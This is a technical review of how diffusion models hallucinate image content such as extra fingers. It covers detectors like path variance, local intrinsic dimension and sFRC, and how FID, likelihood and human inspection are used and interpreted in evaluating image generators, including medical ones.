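Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, gave the first detailed explanation of why diffusion models draw extra fingers. They attributed the error to mode interpolation, in which a model generates something that lies between two modes, or clusters of similar training examples. In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers instead of images, packed tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and then generated 100 million more. Some of these fell between the clusters, where there was almost no training data.

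The cause lies in a prediction that the network makes at every step. Given a noisy value $x_t$, it estimates the clean value $\hat x_0$. Suppose that there are only two clusters, at exactly 1 and 2, and that the noise has a standard deviation of $s$. The best possible estimate is then

$$\hat x_0 = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_t - 1.5)/s^2}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, a noisy value of 1.45 gives an estimate of 1.01, and 1.55 gives 1.99. This jump from one cluster to the other gets sharper as the noise falls. A neural network learns a smoother curve, so for some inputs it predicts values such as 1.4, and a sample can end up between the clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact function, these in-between numbers disappeared. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made them much rarer in the wider gap.

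With pictures, the blending happens inside the network. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its output repeated a shape. In the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with six to eight fingers. The evidence that blending caused this is weaker, because the researchers link the two cases mainly by analogy.

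Later work supports the explanation. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) made the learned function smoother by restricting the network's weights or giving it less data, and got more in-between numbers. They then added a training penalty on smoothness, which cut the share of faulty hands from 11.0% to 5.0% in one comparison. The penalty relies on a rough approximation, so it may also help for other reasons.

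However, an image that falls between clusters is not always faulty. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that people sometimes want a blend of attributes that the training data lack. A face halfway between a smile and a neutral expression is realistic, but a hand halfway between two poses may have too many fingers.

### Predictions that do not settle

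The explanation suggests a detector. Where the learned curve is steep, a small change in the noisy image causes a large change in the predicted clean image. The prediction should therefore keep moving late in the process for a hallucinated image, and settle for a correct one. Aithal and colleagues measure this as the variance of the prediction along the sampling path:

$$\mathrm{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_2 - T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat x_0^{(t)} - \bar x_0\right)^2,$$

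where $\hat x_0^{(t)}$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $\bar x_0$ is the average prediction between steps $T_1$ and $T_2$. Four successive predictions of 2.0 have a variance of zero, while 1.3, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.6 have a variance of 0.025.

The choice of which steps to measure matters. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps for the number experiment. The pictures of shapes settled much earlier, so for those the researchers used steps 850 to 700 in a process that counts down from 1,000.

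| Test | Hallucinations caught | Correct samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 2% |
| Points on a grid | 96% | 5% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 5% |
| Hands | 80% | 19% |

Because hallucinations are rare, many of the detector's alarms would be false in use, even at these rates. If 5% of 7,500 shape images are wrong, the detector flags about 356 of them and about 356 correct ones, so half its alarms are false. For hands, the researchers labelled only 88 correct images and 40 faulty ones. If one in ten hand images were faulty, about two thirds of the alarms would be false at the same rates.

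The detector needs access to the generator, so a customer of a closed service can't use it. A developer can record the predictions during generation. Someone who has the model but only the finished image can add noise to the image and run the predictions from there.

### Too many directions of change

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* examines the possible images around the finished one instead of the path that led to it. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an image could change slightly and still be something the model would generate. A generated hand might turn a little or spread its fingers, but most changes to its pixels would only add noise. Similarly, a point on a sheet of paper can move in only two independent directions without leaving the sheet, even though the room around it has three dimensions.

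Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, estimate this number by adding a little random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image and measuring how badly the model recovers that noise:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The sheet of paper shows why this works. If noise pushes a point off the paper, the model can recognise the displacement, because no genuine point lies there. If noise moves the point along the paper, the result is another valid point and the model has nothing to correct. Each of the two directions along the paper adds an average squared error of 1, so the total is 2. The argument assumes that the noise is very small, and that the surface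 of possible images is nearly flat and evenly populated around the point.

A hallucinated image should have a higher dimension because the model allows changes that real objects do not. If the image can change gradually from five fingers towards six, the number of fingers has become an extra direction of change.

Sobieski and colleagues compared this estimate with path variance and with a third signal, instability, which measures how much the final image changes when they slightly alter the starting noise. Measuring instability takes a lot of computation because the image has to be generated again for each alteration, 32 times in their tests. On 128 generated hands, all three signals separated correct from faulty images well, and local intrinsic dimension did best. The table gives AUROC values for other kinds of image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

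| Images | Path variance | Instability | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Local intrinsic dimension beats path variance in every row, but none of these values is good enough for sorting individual images. They may also overstate performance, since the researchers tuned the noise levels for the best results. On human faces, local intrinsic dimension had an average precision of 0.20, which means that only about a fifth of the flagged faces were faulty, averaged over the possible thresholds.

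The result for shapes is also far below what Aithal and colleagues reported for path variance on nearly the same kind of image. The two groups used different numbers of sampling steps and defined a faulty image differently, which may explain some of the gap. Detection rates of 95% evidently do not hold across set-ups.

Sobieski and colleagues provided better evidence for the idea by altering the sampling process to lower the dimension during a few late steps. Two machine-learning researchers looked at 128 real images to learn what normal variation looks like, then marked the hallucinations in grids of images that different methods had made from the same starting noise. The share of faulty hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, and for human faces it fell from 8.2% to 4.2%. For animal faces the drop, from 6.9% to 5.9%, was within the margin of error. FID for the hands got slightly worse, from 16.3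 to 16.6, despite the large drop in hallucinations.

The two annotators did not know the names of the methods, but each method kept the same position in every grid, so they might have learned to recognise one. Only one annotator provided labels for the comparison of signals on hands. Still, labelling effects alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 20 percentage points.

The same correction is harder to apply to large general-purpose models. On 64 hands from Stable Diffusion XL, it reduced the share of faulty hands from 77.1% to 53.1%, but the researchers found no single setting that worked for every image. They suspect that a correct hand against an elaborate background can have the same dimension as a six-fingered hand against a plain one.

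### Are these signals better than likelihood?

No published study appears to have scored the same labelled images by NLL, so the comparison has to rest on what each quantity measures. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an image with $n$ colour values, the local intrinsic dimension can also be written as

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[n + 2\sigma^2\,\nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(x_t) + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla \log p_\sigma(x_t)\rVert^2\big],$$

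where $p_\sigma$ is the density that the model gives to noisy images. The formula contains the curvature and the slope of the log-density but not its height, which is all that NLL measures. If the density around an image doubled everywhere, the NLL would fall and the estimated dimension would stay the same.

NLL and local intrinsic dimension can both be computed from the denoising error. Aharoni and Pfister obtain the average NLL of a dataset by summing this error over all noise levels, while local intrinsic dimension uses the error at one low noise level. An evaluator can choose that level to suit the fault, and Sobieski and colleagues found that the choice made a large difference. Local intrinsic dimension also needs less computation, with 32 network evaluations per image compared with the hundreds that a diffusion likelihood usually takes.

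Bhosale and colleagues give a reason to expect little from plain likelihood. For an image at distance $\delta$ from a region of real data, they prove that

$$p_\theta(x) \ge C\exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the lowest density on the edge of that region, $S$ limits the slope of the model's log-density and $L$ limits how quickly the slope changes. The NLL of a hallucination can therefore exceed $-\ln C$ by at most $S\delta + L\delta^2/2$ nats. A false image close to real ones may hardly stand out, especially if the model is smooth, which is exactly when it hallucinates most. Without values for $S$ and $L$ the bound gives no usable threshold. A likelihood test must also allow for the typical set, since an NLL can be suspicious by being too low.

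Local intrinsic dimension shares the main weakness of likelihood because it also rises with the complexity of the scene. Path variance, like the generator's own NLL, can miss errors that the generator has learned. For example, if the generator has learned six-fingered hands as a separate cluster, its predictions settle quickly on a sixth finger and the variance looks normal.

### When there is a measurement but no true image

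Comparing a restored scan with the raw measurement behind it can expose intrinsic hallucinations. Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels and gets 100. If a program restores them as 30 and 80, which add up to 110, anyone who knows how the scanner works can reject the result without a true image, unless the scanner's noise could explain the difference.

A restoration of 30 and 70 passes that check, so any hallucination in it is extrinsic: the difference between the two pixels came from the program. Null-space maps, which Bhadra and colleagues proposed, show this kind of content. If the matrix $A$ describes how the scanner turns an image into a measurement, and $A^+$ is its pseudoinverse, any restored image $\hat x$ splits into two parts:

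$$\hat x = A^+A\,\hat x + (I - A^+A)\,\hat x.$$

Here the first part is 50 and 50, which the measurement supports. The second part, which the map displays, is −20 and +20. These add up to zero, so the scanner would record the same sum without them.

Content in the map is unsupported but not necessarily false. The true pixels may be 30 and 70, but only the true image can confirm that. The map can also miss false content. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination Index* that a scanner which records every pixel with some added noise has no null space. The map would be blank, although a denoising program could still invent structures.

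These maps are also hard to use in practice. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* notes that developers may not know the scanner's matrix, that the necessary decomposition can take too much memory, and that there is no general rule for how strong a feature in the map must be to count as a hallucination. In its tests on children's brain scans, the maps missed a brain fold that a network had erased.

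### Three measures that need the true image

The hallucination index of Tivnan and colleagues sounds like something a radiologist could read beside a scan, and they suggest using it as a warning label. It compares two distributions of images. The first, $p$, contains many restorations of the same object from repeated noisy measurements. The second, $q$, contains the true image with ordinary noise added, so nothing in it can be a hallucination. The index is the Hellinger distance between them:

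$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(\hat x)\,q(\hat x)}\,d\hat x}.$$

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a single pixel has a standard deviation of 1 in both distributions and the means differ by 2, the index is 0.63.

Building $q$ requires the true image. Tivnan and colleagues also simulated 64 measurements of each object and assumed that both distributions are Gaussian, with noise that behaves the same way throughout the image. In their experiment with electron microscope images, running more denoising steps reduced the average error but raised the index. Another limitation is that the index is always 1 for a program whose output is treated as noiseless.

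CHEM, from Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, comes closer to a tool for single images. It first converts an image into wavelet coefficients, numbers that each describe the detail at one position and scale. A calibration set of degraded images and their true versions then shows how far the restored coefficients usually are from the true ones. From this, the method sets a radius $R_j$ for each coefficient so that the true value lies within that distance of the restored one with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The score for one coefficient is

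$$\min\big\{\max(|\hat c_j - c_j| - R_j,\ 0),\ \theta\big\},$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the restored value, $c_j$ is the true one and $\theta$ caps the result. With a restored value of 0.8, a true value of 0.2 and a radius of 0.3, the score is 0.3.

The formula contains $c_j$, and Li and colleagues state that the score needs ground truth. For a new image without it, the radii are still available and show where the program tends to be unreliable, but not whether it has invented anything there. The guarantee holds on average over images like those in the calibration set, so it may fail for a new scanner or an unusual patient. It also does not limit false alarms in the usual sense. In an image with 10,000 coefficients and $\alpha = 0.01$, up to about 100 true values will on average fall outside their ranges, whether from invented detail or ordinary error.

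sFRC, from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, compares small patches of a restored scan with the same patches of a reference scan made from complete measurements. It separates each patch into patterns of increasing fineness and calculates, for each level of fineness, the correlation

$$\mathrm{FRC} = \frac{\sum \hat f_1\,\hat f_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum|\hat f_1|^2\,\sum|\hat f_2|^2}},$$

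where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches and the star marks the complex conjugate. The two patches always agree on coarse patterns and disagree on the finest, which are mostly noise. If the correlation drops below a set level too early, sFRC flags the patch. Experts' examples of hallucinations, or null-space maps, determine what counts as too early.

The table shows the results for 196 patches from four brain scans. The researchers also calculated a Hellinger distance for the same scans, for which a lower value is meant to be better.

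| Restoration | Patches flagged by sFRC | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data, standard method | 2 | 0.264 |
| Half the data, standard method | 22 | 0.240 |
| A third of the data, standard method | 60 | 0.233 |
| A third of the data, neural network | 43 | 0.230 |

The two flags in the first row suggest a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The Hellinger distance ranks the rows in nearly the reverse of the expected order, because it summarises whole images and small false regions hardly affect it. The rival method's developers obtained these results from only four scans, but the results agree with those for other whole-image measures in the HalluGen tests.

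sFRC also misses some faults. It failed to flag several altered regions in one CT slice and caught them only in neighbouring slices. Since it needs a complete reference scan, a laboratory can use it to estimate how often a program hallucinates, but a hospital that took a quick scan to avoid a full one has nothing to compare.

### Checking a specific fact

Some hallucinations break a rule that a program can test on the finished image, without access to the generator. Fu and colleagues' finger counter is one such program, and Bhosale and colleagues built others for playing cards and chessboards. Their chess program compares each square with standard pictures of the pieces, reconstructs the position and tests whether it is legal. One diffusion model failed this test on 71% of its boards. The program takes about 2.5 seconds per 100 images, while people need 12 minutes to check 100 hands.

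Bhosale and colleagues set these checkers to raise no false alarms on real images. They could still raise false alarms on generated ones, for example if a smudged bishop made the program misread a legal position. Each checker also tests only its own rule, so a chessboard with impossible shadows would pass.

Segmentation could provide similar checks for anatomy. If a network outlines the optic disc in a retinal image, a program can count the outlines and reject an image with two. There is little evidence on how often such checks fail. A network trained only on normal eyes might outline one disc whatever the image contains.

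The closest test used a classifier that Sobieski and colleagues trained to recognise five types of bleeding in brain CT scans. They ran it on scans that a diffusion model had reconstructed from incomplete data. Its average precision fell from 0.38 on the true scans to 0.27 on the reconstructions, and their correction raised it to 0.31. Calculating these figures required the true diagnoses. Without them, a positive result cannot show whether the patient has a bleed or the diffusion model introduced one. The classifier was also not very accurate even on true scans.

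### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can look for many faults at once and needs only the image and a question. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, 2026) tested 20 such models on 950 images with 3,681 human-written multiple-choice questions. The best model flagged 99.37% of the images with visible artefacts, but it answered all four questions about the artefact correctly for only 53.26% of those images. If its mistakes on the four questions were independent, its accuracy on each would be about 85%.

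The models often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as pointing to the wrong region or describing a defect that was not there. The 99.37% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a model that flagged every image would score 100%. Zhang found that models sensitive to artefacts often reported faults in clean images, while those with few false alarms achieved this largely by missing real artefacts. The test covers conspicuous artefacts, so its results are weaker evidence of how well models detect a false lesion that looks like ordinary tissue.

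The wording of the question affects what a model's verdict can mean. Under one prompt in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of models as judges, the model must penalise anatomical errors, rendering errors, weak composition and departures from the text prompt, then make one overall decision. An image could lose for any of these reasons. Someone looking for hallucinations would do better to ask how many fingers each hand has and where they are, and to ask the same questions about real photographs to measure how often the model reports errors that aren't there.

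## Which scores should be reported together, and what do disagreements between them mean?

The scores to report depend on the decision they support. Choosing between two generators requires comparing whole sets of images. Filtering a generator's output requires a score for each image, and approving a generator for use requires an estimate of how often it fails.

### Three decisions

The most useful report for choosing between generators combines a Fréchet distance with precision and recall, because the distance alone does not separate poor images from missing variety. Computing the distance with DINOv2 as well as Inception-v3 makes it harder for a generator to score well by matching one network's features. Held-out NLL is worth adding if all the generators report the same kind of value on the same version of the dataset. Average BRISQUE is not enough to choose a generator, because one that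 repeated a single clean picture could have the best average.

Developers often accept a shortcut that speeds up a generator if FID stays the same or falls, inferring that image quality has not dropped. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* calls this inference invalid because better images sometimes have a worse FID, so a lower FID may hide a loss of quality. If the sampler is deterministic, the fast and slow versions can instead be compared image by image, starting both from the same noise and using the slow version's output as the reference.

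FID and recall can't filter single images because they don't give each generated image its own score. A learned no-reference score can catch blur and compression, the distance to the nearest real image can catch unusual pictures, and a rule such as a finger count can catch one kind of false content. Running the filter on real images too helps show what it responds to. If it rejects 5% of the generated images and 4% of the real ones, it is probably responding mostly to the images' subject matter.

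Even together, NLL, FID and BRISQUE are not enough to approve a generator for use. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* lists six things to check in synthetic medical images: fidelity, diversity, whether each image shows what the user requested, usefulness for the task, privacy and fairness. The three scores help mainly with the first two. A model with a good FID may even have a privacy problem, since *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that a model gets a very good FID by memorising a small sample of the data.

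To find out whether generated images are useful for a task, they have to be tested on that task. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) tests whether synthetic faces rank 24 face-recognition models in the same order as real faces do. Synthetic sets with extremely high Fréchet distances from real ones reproduced the ranking poorly, but two of the best sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, reproduced it better than CemiFace despite having higher distances. The study concludes that a low distance is necessary but not sufficient.

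### How large must a difference in FID be?

An evaluator should compare two FIDs only if they were computed with the same number of images, resizing program, file format and reference set. The number of images matters even at commonly used sizes. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), FIDs from 25,000 images averaged 0.66 higher than FIDs from 50,000. The order of the methods was the same at both sizes, but a table that mixed the two sizes could have put them in the wrong order.

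FID also varies by chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one diffusion model, changing only the random seed, and computed ten FIDs from each. The average was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.14 across repeated draws from one network and 0.44 across the averages of the 25 networks. Repeating only the sampling therefore misses most of the variation between training runs.

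Across four model sizes and many training lengths, FID mostly varied by 1 to 2% between training runs, with a median of 1.3%. Dufour and colleagues advise treating gaps below about 2% as inconclusive, but a gap slightly above 2% is also weak evidence. If each run varies by 1.3%, the difference between two runs varies by $\sqrt{2} \times 1.3 = 1.8\%$, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2% over a quarter of the time. A 95% threshold would be about 3.6%, which fits the 3 to 4% they give elsewhere in the paper. Averaging five training runs of each recipe would lower the threshold to 1.6%.

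Someone choosing between two finished networks can ignore the variation from retraining. Repeated draws vary by only about 0.4%, which gives a threshold of 1.1%. All these percentages come from one family of models on ImageNet, and other generators may vary more or less.

A method can look better simply because its training run was lucky. For the largest model, the luckiest run needed half as many training steps as the unluckiest to reach the same FID. Guidance should stay fixed across networks or follow one stated tuning rule, because when Dufour and colleagues tuned it separately for each network, 8 of the 25 moved at least five places in the ranking.

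### A test with known likelihoods

Nobody can compute a generator's true divergence from real photographs, because the probability of a photograph is unknown. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using artificial images as the real data. They drew 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, an autoregressive model trained on ImageNet. Image-GPT gives the exact probability $r(x)$ of any such image.

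They then trained autoregressive models in four sizes and VAEs in two sizes on 70,000 of these images, saving a copy of each model every five epochs, or passes through the data. With $q$ for a trained model's distribution, they estimated two divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\log\frac{r(x)}{q(x)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\right].$$

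The first mainly penalises a model for leaving out images that the data contain, and the second for producing images that the data lack.

To see whether the usual scores rank similar models correctly, they left out the early stages of training and compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The last column of the table converts $\tau$ to the share in the same order, $(1+\tau)/2$, assuming no ties.

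| Score | Kendall's $\tau$ with $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,q)$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| FID extrapolated to unlimited images | 0.81 | 90% |
| FID with correct resizing | 0.79 | 90% |
| KID | 0.78 | 89% |
| FID | 0.70 | 85% |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 79% |
| Inception Score, extrapolated | 0.47 | 73% |

The two divergences agreed on the order of 94% of model pairs. FID ordered about one pair in seven differently from the first divergence, and the Inception Score about one in five. These averages include some easy pairs, so the error rate for the closest models is probably higher. Among the best models, FID could change considerably while both divergences hardly changed.

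Betzalel and colleagues recommend replacing FID with its extrapolated version and dropping the Inception Score. Both suggestions seem sound. They also suggest reporting several variants of FID together with KID, but these scores use the same features and largely repeat one another. KID and correctly resized FID had a $\tau$ of 0.97.

The study doesn't prove that FID was wrong wherever it disagreed with the divergences, because it didn't include human comparisons of the images. Likelihood depends heavily on faint detail and FID more on shapes, so some changes in FID may have reflected visible improvements that barely affected the divergences.

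### Real images as a baseline

A raw Fréchet distance has no obvious scale. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) split real microscope images of tissue into two halves and measured the distance between them with six networks, using 25,000 images from each half. The distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, although the images were the same each time.

Like Yang and colleagues, Bhat and colleagues divide each distance by a baseline measured between real images, here the distance between the two halves of the real set. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) had used the same kind of ratio with a random split. In a comparison of two tissue collections, dividing by the baseline reduced the relative spread between Bhat and colleagues' six networks from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the baseline barely reduced the spread, because it left each network on its own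 scale.

The ratio depends on the number of images, because the baseline consists largely of sampling bias. Suppose the true distance is 4 and sampling adds 2 at 25,000 images. The ratio is $6/2 = 3$. At 50,000 images, sampling adds 1, and the ratio rises to $5/1 = 5$ although the generator has not changed. Ratios from studies that use different numbers of images are therefore not directly comparable. Medical evaluators should also split the images by patient, because having images of the same patient in both halves would make the baseline too low.

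A baseline doesn't remove the choice of network. Bhat and colleagues compared two tissue generators, and CytoSyn had a lower ratio than PixCell with five of the six networks. With Inception-v3, PixCell was slightly ahead, at 1.96 against 2.14. They say that the ranking follows a split between networks that are more and less sensitive to differences between collections, but their own table does not support this, since two of the three sensitive networks also favoured CytoSyn. (The paper also promotes a compression program from the company where several of them work, though the baseline method does not depend on it.)

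Precision and recall need a baseline too. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for held-out ImageNet photographs, and 0.81 and 0.60 for the diffusion model SiT-XL/2. The model's images are more typical and less varied than the photographs, so its higher precision does not mean that they are more realistic.

### A medical example with two baselines

*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, July 2026) reports FID beside two real-data baselines. Its generators draw a lesion inside a chosen box on a healthy brain scan and leave the rest untouched. The "pathological" scans used for comparison contain artificial lesions that earlier researchers inserted into healthy scans.

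| Scans compared | GAN experiment | Diffusion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and other healthy scans | 27.87 | Not reported |
| Healthy and pathological scans | 41.75 | 5.84 |
| Generated and pathological scans | 41.69 | 7.61 |

If the GAN had left every healthy scan unchanged, its expected FID would have been about 41.75. A perfect generator would have scored about the same as one batch of pathological scans compared with another. Wilming and colleagues do not report that value, but the 27.87 between healthy batches is a reasonable substitute. On this scale, the GAN closed less than 1% of the gap between unchanged scans and a perfect generator's output, and the diffusion model scored worse than unchanged scans would have.

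In their abstract, Wilming and colleagues present scores near the healthy-against-pathological baseline as a success, but in the results they concede that a direct reading would be "no improvement over the healthy baseline". They argue that the unchanged background dominates FID, which is plausible for such small edits. But the pathological scans are also mostly healthy tissue, and FID separated those from healthy scans. The background therefore fully explains the scores only if the inserted lesions were larger or more conspicuous than the generated ones.

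The baselines also show that the two generators' raw scores are not comparable. The healthy and pathological scans were 41.75 apart in one experiment and 5.84 apart in the other, probably because the image and batch sizes differed. Wilming and colleagues suggest measuring the distance on the edited patches alone. That would be the right next check, with patches from pathological scans as the baseline.

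### The worst images beside the average

An average can hide a small number of ruined images. Suppose that one generator produces 980 images with a BRISQUE score of 20 and 20 images with a score of 80, while every image from a second generator scores 21.2. Both generators average 21.2, but the worst 1% of images from the first score 80.

A report should give the 95th and 99th percentiles of a per-image score as well as its average. It should give the same percentiles for real images of the same size, because real photographs have bad scores too, especially if they show unusual textures. With 1,000 images, only ten lie beyond the 99th percentile, so a person can inspect them all. The best-scoring images are also worth inspecting, because some kinds of noise improve BRISQUE and blur usually lowers the NLL.

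### What disagreements suggest

The interpretations in this table are inferences from how the scores work, and each should be confirmed or rejected using the check in the last column.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good FID, but a bad tail of BRISQUE scores | A few damaged images that FID dilutes; or clean drawings and dark backgrounds that differ from camera photographs | Look at the worst 1% beside the worst 1% of real images |
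| Good BRISQUE, but poor FID | Little variety; different subjects or compositions from the reference set; mismatched resizing; noise that BRISQUE misses | Repeat FID with matched processing, then compare precision and recall with a real baseline |
| High likelihood, but low diversity | An NLL computed on generated images, which favours repetition; or sampling settings that narrow the output | Find out which images and which model the NLL used, then measure recall at several settings |
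| Very good FID, but poor held-out likelihood | Memorised training images; or a model that gets shapes right and faint detail wrong | Compare distances to the nearest training image for generated and held-out real images |
| All three good, but wrong content | An error too small or too plausible to affect the scores; or one that the training data share | Count or measure the content, ask an expert, and test the images on the intended task |

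When a model has high likelihood but low diversity, it matters a great deal whether the likelihood was measured on held-out images. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) reports that losing whole kinds of image strongly worsens held-out bits per dimension, while FID and the Inception Score hardly change when most of a dataset is missing, although FID does rise once enough whole classes disappear. If a model has a good held-out likelihood but its images look alike, the sampling settings are therefore the first thing to check. Strong guidance, for example, can reduce the variety of the output without changing the network whose likelihood was measured.

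When single-image scores are good and FID is poor, it helps to check whether the average image has shifted or the variety has changed. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* found both in Stable Diffusion's images. They had shifted towards simpler compositions, and their variance along a direction related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings was only 0.56 times that of the COCO photographs. A score computed from one image would not penalize either change.

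A set of images can also have the wrong content because of how the images are combined. Bhat and colleagues built two collections of artificial microscope slides from the same mix of tissue tiles. Each slide contained one type of tissue in the first collection and two types in the second. The distance between the collections was only 0.026 when measured on the pooled tiles, but 8.36 when measured with a network that summarises whole slides, although a second such network showed no difference. An evaluator should therefore score the unit that people will use, which in pathology is often the slide.

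### How many images should a person inspect?

Human inspection is less common than it should be. Of 160 studies in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a review of medical imaging, 63.1% used automated scores, 31.2% used human readers and 23.8% used both. Most of the studies with human readers left out relevant details of their methods.

Inspecting a random sample gives a limit on the fault rate. If a share $p$ of the output is faulty, the chance that $n$ random images contain no faults is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

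$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 randomly drawn images can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.99%. If the reviewer finds one fault, this limit rises to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no faults.

The random sample must come from the output that users will receive, after any filtering. The worst-scoring images can help show what goes wrong, but they can't replace the random sample because they don't show how often it goes wrong.

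The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer notices only 70% of them, the limit after 300 clean images rises to about 1.4%. An evaluator can estimate the share noticed by hiding images with known faults in the sample. A clean inspection is no evidence against faults that experts cannot recognise, such as the false tissue in the HalluGen brain scans.

Reviewers may judge generated images better when they see real ones alongside them. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists who could compare generated scans with real ones identified most of the generated scans they had previously missed. But recognising that a scan is artificial is a different task from noticing that its anatomy is wrong.

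The rating form should separate these faults. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* uses a four-point scale on which 0 means the image does not look real and 1 means it looks real but does not show the specified type of tumour. The two higher ratings are for images of the right type, with or without flaws. The number of images at each rating is more informative than the average, because a convincing picture of the wrong tumour may do more harm than an obvious fake.

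A sample that is large enough overall may still be too small for a rare group. If one tumour type makes up a tenth of the output, 300 random images contain about 30 examples of it. Even if none of those 30 has a fault, that type's true fault rate could still be as high as about 10%.
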